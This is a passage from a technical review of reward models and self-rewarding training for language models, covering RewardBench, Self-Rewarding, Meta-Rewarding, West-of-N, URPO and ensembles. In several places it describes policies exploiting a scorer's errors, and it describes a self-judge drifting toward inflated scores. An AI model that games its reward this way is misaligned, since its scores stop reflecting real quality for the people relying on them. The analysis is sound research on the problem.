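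They trained four policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using 13 reward models for each, and again used ArmoRM to define the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, and picking the reward model that scored highest on it usually sacrificed less true reward. But the rank correlations with the gain stayed below 0.4 for every version of accuracy, and some were negative. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to write did not help consistently. The pattern was similar when a GPT model, rather than ArmoRM, judged the trained policies.

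A correlation below 0.4 leaves most of the differences between trained policies unexplained. This may be partly because the measure describes the policy before training. As the average score rises, an answer that was above average may fall below it, and the policy writes answers that were too rare to appear in the test.

### Picking answers and training on them

*RewardBench 2* (2025) replaces the original benchmark's prompts with new ones written by people. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it, which leaves more room to tell good ones apart. *RewardBench 2* reports that its scores correlate highly with how well reward models work in practice, both for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning. Lai and colleagues read the results more cautiously, saying that the scores predict best-of-n results well but often fail to predict how good a trained policy will be.

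Such a difference would be expected, because best-of-n stays close to the starting policy at the usual values of n, whereas reinforcement learning can make a rare error common by rewarding it repeatedly. Training on best-and-worst pairs falls between the two, because the reward model selects the pairs much as it does in best-of-n, but the policy then learns whatever the chosen answers have in common.

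A benchmark that ranks reward models without reference to a policy also doesn't measure how well a reward model suits a particular policy. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the ranking of the public reward models changed from one policy to the next. Building the reward model and the policy from the same base model might help, because the reward model may be better at telling apart the answers the policy tends to write. It might also hurt, because both may have learned the same errors, such as the false tip about the freezer.

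### Testing a scorer on its future policy

A developer can measure accuracy on the policy's own answers by sampling several answers to each training prompt and having people, or a much stronger judge, label some of the pairs. In Razin and colleagues' table, the trained reward model with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback answers had the lowest on the policy's own, so accuracy on benchmark pairs can't replace this measurement. With 500 pairs and an accuracy of about 65%, the standard error is 2.1 points, as large as the difference between the first and third reward models in that table. Distinguishing reward models with similar accuracy is therefore expensive, because it takes thousands of labels.

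Average accuracy over all pairs can also hide the errors that matter most, such as those among the best answers. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites research in which pessimistic evaluations, which look for a reward model's weaknesses, predicted the trained policy's performance better than averages did. Breaking accuracy down by prompt type, answer length and score range is a simple way to start looking for such weaknesses.

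A developer can measure the spread of a reward model's scores without labels. For reinforcement learning, the developer puts the candidate models' scores on a common scale and compares their variance over the sampled answers. For preference pairs, the share of tied answers and the gap between the best and worst scores are more informative. These measures mean little without accuracy, as RM-Gemma-2B shows.

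A reward model's resistance to exploitation is its hardest property to test before training, because the policy may not yet write the answers that would exploit it. Best-of-n sampling with a large n reveals some of these answers. At n = 64, the selected answers have a KL divergence of about 3.2 nats from the policy, and people can check whether they are better than typical answers. This check finds only faults that appear within a few dozen samples. A short training run reveals more if the developer tracks answer length, style-controlled win rates and results on tests with checkable answers alongside the reward.

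## Updating or replacing the reward model

Every scorer in the previous section stayed fixed while the policy trained. A developer can also update or replace the scorer during training by letting the policy judge its own answers, retraining a separate reward model, or building preference pairs without scores. Such a change can raise the limit on the policy's gains only if it adds information the old scorer lacked.

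Retraining a reward model on its own labels adds no new information about which answer is better. The reward model in the bread example wrongly prefers C, giving it a 71% chance of beating A. If it labels C as the better answer and a copy of it trains on that label, the copy's estimate moves towards 100%.

### When the reward is the policy's own probability

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an extreme form of self-judgement, in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the policy already gives it. Putting r = log π₀ into the formula for the optimal policy gives

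π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, each round squares the ratio of any two answers' probabilities. A policy that writes C twice as often as A will write it 4 times as often after one round, 16 times after two and 256 times after three. The most frequent answer therefore becomes nearly the only one. This helps on prompts where that answer is right, but nearly eliminates the right answer on the others.

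A policy that grades answers under a judging prompt can do better, because judging may draw on knowledge that the policy did not use while writing. Self-rewarding methods depend on this difference. For example, a model that writes the false tip about the freezer may still give it a lower score when prompted to assess it carefully.

### Self-Rewarding Language Models

The best-known case against fixed reward models is *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which argues that human preference data limit a reward model's quality and that a frozen reward model can't improve along with the policy. The paper instead uses one model to both generate answers and judge them. Since judging an answer is a form of instruction following, training that improves instruction following should also make the model a better judge.

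Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B and 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. They used another 1,630 examples to train the model to judge responses. To make these examples, they trained a version of the model on only the human-written answers and had it write verdicts on responses that people had already ranked. They kept the verdicts whose scores agreed with the human ranking.

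The judging prompt adds up to five points. An answer earns a point for each of these:

- it is relevant to the question;
- it covers a substantial part of the question;
- it answers the basic elements in a useful way;
- it is a clear, well-organised answer from an assistant's perspective;
- it shows expert knowledge and fits the user's question without superfluous material.

The prompt's wording mattered a great deal. Before the model had seen any judging examples, it agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs with this prompt, but on only 26.6% with a prompt that described five levels of quality to choose from. Random guessing would get half the pairs right, so many ties were probably counted as errors with the second prompt.

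In each round of self-rewarding, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and judged each answer three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a DPO pair, unless they tied.

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training data | human examples | 3,964 self-judged pairs | 6,942 self-judged pairs |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
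| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |

The experiment tests two rounds of self-rewarding, since round 1 contains none. The judge's agreement rose by 3.0 points over those two rounds. The human rankings had already raised it by 13.6 points, from 65.1% to 78.7%, so they account for most of the judge's improvement.

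The win rates are not corrected for answer length, which more than doubled. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and found a growing advantage over the baseline, but people can favour long answers too. The main results also lack a run in which the round-1 judge labelled all the pairs, so we cannot tell whether the policy improved because its judge did or whether two rounds with the first judge would have worked as well.

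### Training the judge on its own judgements

Self-rewarding trains the judge only as a by-product. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a step that trains the judge directly. The same model writes answers, judges them, and then acts as a "meta-judge" that compares its own judgements.

The model wrote seven answers to each prompt and judged each answer 11 times. The meta-judge then compared the judgements of the answer whose scores varied most, two at a time and in both orders, and picked the one that applied the five-point criteria more accurately. The highest- and lowest-ranked judgements became a DPO pair for training the judge. A separate set of pairs trained the model to write better answers.

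The team began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gave it the same kind of judging examples as Yuan and colleagues, and ran both methods for four rounds. To keep answers from getting longer, the team allowed a shorter answer to be chosen in both runs when several had similar scores.

| Measure and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate, Self-Rewarding | 25.47% | 26.93% | 30.38% | 34.87% | 35.49% |
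| Length-controlled win rate, Meta-Rewarding | 25.47% | 27.85% | 32.66% | 35.45% | 39.44% |
| Agreement with people, Self-Rewarding | 63.20% | 63.04% | 64.14% | 60.23% | 61.48% |
| Agreement with people, Meta-Rewarding | 63.20% | 57.73% | 66.64% | 63.35% | 62.96% |

In Meta-Rewarding, the policy kept improving, but the judge's agreement with people peaked in the second round and then fell back to about where it had started. The team suspects that the judge had adapted to the model's own answers, while this test used answers written by people. On answers from the starting model, the judge's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 61.7% to 64.5%, but plain Self-Rewarding reached 64.4% without any judge training.

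The meta-judge deteriorated quickly. It preferred the judgement with the higher score in 63% of cases in the first round and 98% in the second. When two judgements gave the same score, it chose the first one 88% of the time, up from 48%. Since the winning judgements became the judge's training data, the judge's average score for the same model's answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The meta-judge's mild preference for higher scores grew until it decided almost every comparison, as one would expect from a scorer with no outside reference. A useful side effect was that the judge began to give scores such as 4.5 and 4.9, although the prompt asked for whole numbers, which made ties less common.

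Meta-Rewarding trained its judge only in the first two rounds, and its largest lead over Self-Rewarding, 4 points, came well after that training had ended. The two runs also used different length settings in the fourth round. A setting closer to Meta-Rewarding's raised the Self-Rewarding result only to 35.8%, so length control probably explains little of the gap. On Arena-Hard, the final scores were 29.1% for Meta-Rewarding and 27.3% for Self-Rewarding, a difference within the margin of error.

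Comparisons with outside scorers give stronger support for self-judgement. When Starling-RM-34B, a separate reward model, chose the answer pairs in the first round, the win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% under self-judgement. Meta-Rewarding's final win rate of 39.4% is also about level with the 38.8% that SPPO reached with PairRM from the same starting model. However, the two methods used different prompts and amounts of computation, and Meta-Rewarding needed about 385,000 judgements per round.

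### Does the judge need to change?

Repeating the experiment with a frozen judge would show whether changes to the judge help or harm. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, using Llama-3.1-8B and prompts from a safety dataset. GPT-5 supplied the reference verdicts. At the start, it approved 89.9% of the policy's answers and agreed with 84.8% of the policy's verdicts on them.

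Zhu and colleagues first changed the quality of the labels. With the policy's own labels, answer quality rose by 2.3 points over three rounds. When they corrected wrong labels, it rose by up to 5.7 points, so the judge's errors limited the gain in this experiment. Reversing 5% of the correct labels reduced the gain to 0.3 points, and reversing 15% produced a loss of 13.3 points.

This tolerance for errors is much lower than Gao and colleagues found with a fixed set of labels, and a comparison with a frozen judge helps explain why. Two runs began with the same update, on labels where 15% of the correct ones had been reversed. Over the next two rounds, quality fell by another 12.8 points when the changing policy judged its own answers, but by only 0.1 points when the judge stayed frozen. With far worse labels, quality fell by another 48.8 points with the changing judge and 6.0 points with the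 frozen one.

The reason is that both roles use the same weights. If g is the gradient of the loss for writing answers and h the gradient of the loss for judging them, a small training step of size η changes the judging loss by about

−η · (g · h)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, the product g · h is positive and learning to answer also improves the judge, as Yuan and colleagues hoped. Wrong labels can turn g far enough to make the product negative. The training step then makes the judge worse, so the judge supplies worse labels in the next round. Zhu and colleagues prove this for a single step, but they don't prove that the decline must continue from round to round.

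They also tested a way to limit the effect. At the start of each round, they identified which weight changes would alter the judge's verdicts on 16 sample answers, then halved that part of every update. The smallest model tested, Llama-3.2-3B, benefited most from this protection. Under ordinary self-rewarding, its answer quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4% in three rounds, even without tampered labels or prompts. With the protection, it fell only to 84.4%. For three stronger models, the protection lowered the final result by just 0.2 to 0.3 points, so letting the judge change freely contributed very little to their gains.

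The 84.8% does not establish a general threshold for safe self-rewarding. If each verdict is yes or no, a judge that approved every answer would have agreed with GPT-5 in 89.9% of cases at the start, yet its labels would have taught the policy nothing. GPT-5 both corrected the labels and graded the trained policy, so some of the 5.7-point gain may reflect GPT-5's particular preferences.

### Judging one step at a time

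Yuan and colleagues' models hardly improved at mathematics. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute this to scoring whole solutions, which cannot show where the reasoning went wrong. In their test, GPT-4o's agreement with human judgement was 0.88 when it compared two individual steps and 0.32 when it scored complete solutions.

Their policy therefore writes six candidates for the next step of a solution and compares each with the others. The candidate with the most wins and the one with the fewest form a DPO pair. The policy continues the solution from the winning step and repeats this until it reaches an answer.

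With the step-by-step method, a 72-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.9% to 60.6% over three rounds. Plain self-rewarding, which scores whole solutions, started at 57.1%, reached 58.7% after one round and ended at 55.8%. Much of the step-by-step method's improvement came from two short competition tests, on which the model solved eight more problems in total. On the other four benchmarks, it gained 1.3 points on average.

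The benchmarks have fixed answers, so these results do not depend on a judge's preferences. The policy improved over the three rounds, while its judge's accuracy was 95.6% both before and after. This suggests a more modest reading of self-rewarding, in which the policy learns what the judge could already recognise and updating the judge adds little.

Most of the judging skill again came from outside the model. The same model had an accuracy of 73.4% before training on about 4,200 example judgements. Zhang and colleagues made these examples by training a separate model on a large collection of labelled reasoning steps and having it pick good and bad steps. OpenAI's o1 then wrote the judgements, and the researchers kept only those that agreed with the separate model's choice. The test set was made the same way, so the 95.6% measures agreement with these two models rather than with mathematicians.

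### One model with outside labels throughout

Outside labels can also enter the loop continuously rather than only at the start. In the method of Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, each batch of reinforcement learning mixes three kinds of task:

- mathematics and programming problems, which a program checks;
- sets of answers that people or other models have already ranked, which the policy must rank;
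- open-ended prompts, for which the policy writes eight answers and scores them itself.

For the ranking task, the reward is Kendall's τ, the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If the correct order of the bread answers were A, C, E, B, D, a policy that swapped A and C would get nine pairs right and one wrong, for a reward of 0.8. Lu and colleagues leave out the open-ended prompts for the first 100 training steps, so that the policy learns to judge before its judgments are used as rewards.

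They compared this with the usual arrangement, in which a separate reward model trains on the same preference data and then stays frozen. The table gives AlpacaEval scores, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Starting model | Before training | Frozen reward model | URPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.61 | 42.24 | 44.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after supervised training | 14.53 | 39.38 | 42.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.75 | 36.77 | 39.25 |
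| Llama 3.1 8B with extra reasoning training | 28.70 | 36.15 | 41.49 |

URPO was ahead by 2.5 to 5.3 points in all four cases, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But a changing judge may not be the cause, because URPO also trains the policy to rank answers. Learning to rank answers apparently helped Qwen2.5-7B solve mathematics problems. On recent AIME problems, the model scored 16.5% with URPO and 12.1% with the frozen reward model, although a program rather than a judge checked the mathematics answers in both runs. Qwen3-8B showed no such advantage, scoring 21.3% with URPO and 22.5% with the frozen reward model.

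Lu and colleagues also varied the training data for Qwen2.5-7B and tested the resulting judges on RewardBench:

| Training data | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 57.22 |
| Checkable problems and self-scored prompts | 62.39 |
| Ranked answers only (the separate reward model) | 83.55 |
| Ranked answers and self-scored prompts | 84.70 |
| Ranked answers and checkable problems | 85.15 |

The judge slightly outperformed the separate reward model when it had ranked answers, but remained poor without them, even with the help of checkable problems. The model that scored 85.15 never trained on its own scores, so this result does not show that self-rewarding succeeded, and the model reached only 31.43 on AlpacaEval. Lu and colleagues give no RewardBench result for the mixture of all three tasks that produced the 44.84.

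The ranked answers include answers from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated, and a model from the same family judged the AlpacaEval answers. This overlap may inflate both runs' scores, but it does not obviously favour URPO, since both runs used these data.

### Retraining a separate reward model on new answers

A reward model with its own weights avoids the feedback that arises when one model both answers and judges. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) retrain such a model on pairs of the policy's answers. They first train a base model on human preferences. The policy then generates 64 answers to each new prompt, and the base model picks the best and the worst in a tournament. Finally, they train a new reward model on an equal mixture of these pairs and the original human preference pairs.

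Picking the best and worst from more answers makes wrong labels less likely. In the earlier Gaussian example, the best and worst of five answers were in the right order on 92% of prompts, compared with over 99% for the best and worst of 64. Pace and colleagues also try two filters. One keeps only the pairs on which the base model is most confident, and the other drops answers that the policy would be unlikely to write.

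They also prove a guarantee. Suppose the base model's estimate of the probability that one answer beats another is never off by more than ε. With enough answers, some pair will be so unequal that everyone would order it the same way, and the base model must give that ordering a probability of at least 1 − ε. The pair it selects has an estimated probability at least as high, so the true probability that it is ordered correctly is at least 1 − 2ε, or 80% when ε = 0.1.

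The assumption is demanding because it has to hold for every pair, including those with extreme scores. Correct labels also don't remove bias. If the base model favours long answers, the new reward model learns this preference from the pairs.

West-of-N raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out human labels by up to about 2.3%. Earlier work had found that doubling the human data raises it by about 1%. GPT-4 and a judge trained on separate human labels also found improvements in best-of-64 sampling and in policies trained by reinforcement learning. Since the base reward model supplied all the new labels, the gain must come from the choice of answers. Much of the human data compared answers from other models, while the new pairs come from the current policy, so training on them helps the reward model apply its existing preferences more reliably to that policy's answers.

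The gains were larger when the base model was better, so scoring quality limits this method too. One round of retraining does not show how far the process can continue. Pairs that the policy wrote in later rounds would help keep the reward model up to date, but the previous reward model would still label them, whereas Wolf and colleagues' experiment used fresh labels.

### Pairs without scores

Xiang and colleagues' method needs no scorer, because the policy writes one answer under a good principle and one under a bad principle. A 72-billion-parameter model wrote these principles, so the method draws on that model's knowledge of what makes an answer good or bad.

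The label is right if the policy follows both principles, so there is no need to detect small differences in quality. However, the two answers can differ only in ways that the policy can produce on request. Suppose the good principle is to give accurate storage advice and the bad one is to give careless advice. A policy that has learned the false tip about the freezer may include it in both answers, and training on the pair will not correct it. A scorer with the right knowledge could catch this error, but a principle can do so only if it mentions freezers.

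Pace and colleagues compared West-of-N with labels from a general LLM judge and with RLCD, an older method that also creates pairs with contrasting prompts. West-of-N improved their reward models more than either. But other models had written the answers for RLCD, which puts RLCD at a disadvantage when the reward model later has to score the policy's own answers. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against methods such as Xiang and colleagues', where the policy writes both answers.

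### More judges, or better evidence

An ensemble combines several reward models, usually by averaging their scores. This helps to the extent that their errors differ. If each model's error has variance v and the errors of any two models have a correlation of c, the average of k models has an error variance of

v · (c + (1 − c)/k)

Averaging reward models shrinks the second term but not the first, which is the error they all share, so training can exploit that error as easily as before. In the Gaussian example, where one model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, averaging four models with uncorrelated errors would raise this to 85%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, four models reach 79%, and adding more models cannot raise accuracy above about 80%.

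Judgements drawn repeatedly from one model share the most errors, since they come from the same weights. Meta-Rewarding found that using more than 11 judgements per answer gave a similar or worse correlation with human judgements. Wolf and colleagues' small reward models also gained little from averaging. Models with different training data and different base models should share fewer errors, but they could still all have learned the same popular misconception.

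Agreement between judges does not show that they are right, because a judge that repeats the same mistake in every round will still produce consistent rankings. CREAM, a variant of self-rewarding, weights each pair by how well the judge's rankings agree from one round to the next. When Zhu and colleagues prioritized prompts on which the judge was often wrong, answer quality under CREAM still fell sharply.

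Removing a shared error requires evidence other than another opinion of the same kind. People can label new answers, but this is slow and costs money. A search tool can answer the question about the freezer, which is why Zhou and colleagues let GPT-4o search the web before it picks a pair. A program can check a calculation at almost no cost, but it cannot judge whether an explanation is clear. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that such checks may help somewhat in other subjects too, since adding checkable problems to the ranked answers raised the RewardBench score by 1.6 points.

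### Information, cost and evidence

| Approach | New information | Main cost | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy as its own judge | None after the initial judging examples, unless outside labels continue | Many judgements per answer | Higher win rates; collapse with a weak judge |
| Separate reward model, retrained on its own labels | The policy's current answers | 64 answers per prompt, a tournament and retraining | Up to 2.3% higher accuracy on human labels |
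| Contrasting principles | Principles from a larger model | Use of the larger model | Win rate of 35.0%, against 22.0% with ready-made pairs |
| Outside checks | Human labels, search results or test results | Labelling or tools; many qualities have no automatic check | With fresh labels from the source of true reward, less overoptimisation in later rounds |

To test directly whether an update changes the limit, researchers would train a policy with a fixed scorer until the gains stop, then update the scorer and continue training. None of the self-judging experiments did this. Zhu and colleagues came close by using GPT-5 to correct the labels while keeping the policy and the training method the same. Wolf and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing retraining.

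The reliability of these results also depends on the evaluator. The step-by-step mathematics results need no judge, and West-of-N's accuracy gain is measured against human labels. The Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding win rates come from GPT-4 models, which share no weights with the Llama judges but may share their preferences, including the preference for longer responses that Meta-Rewarding had to control.
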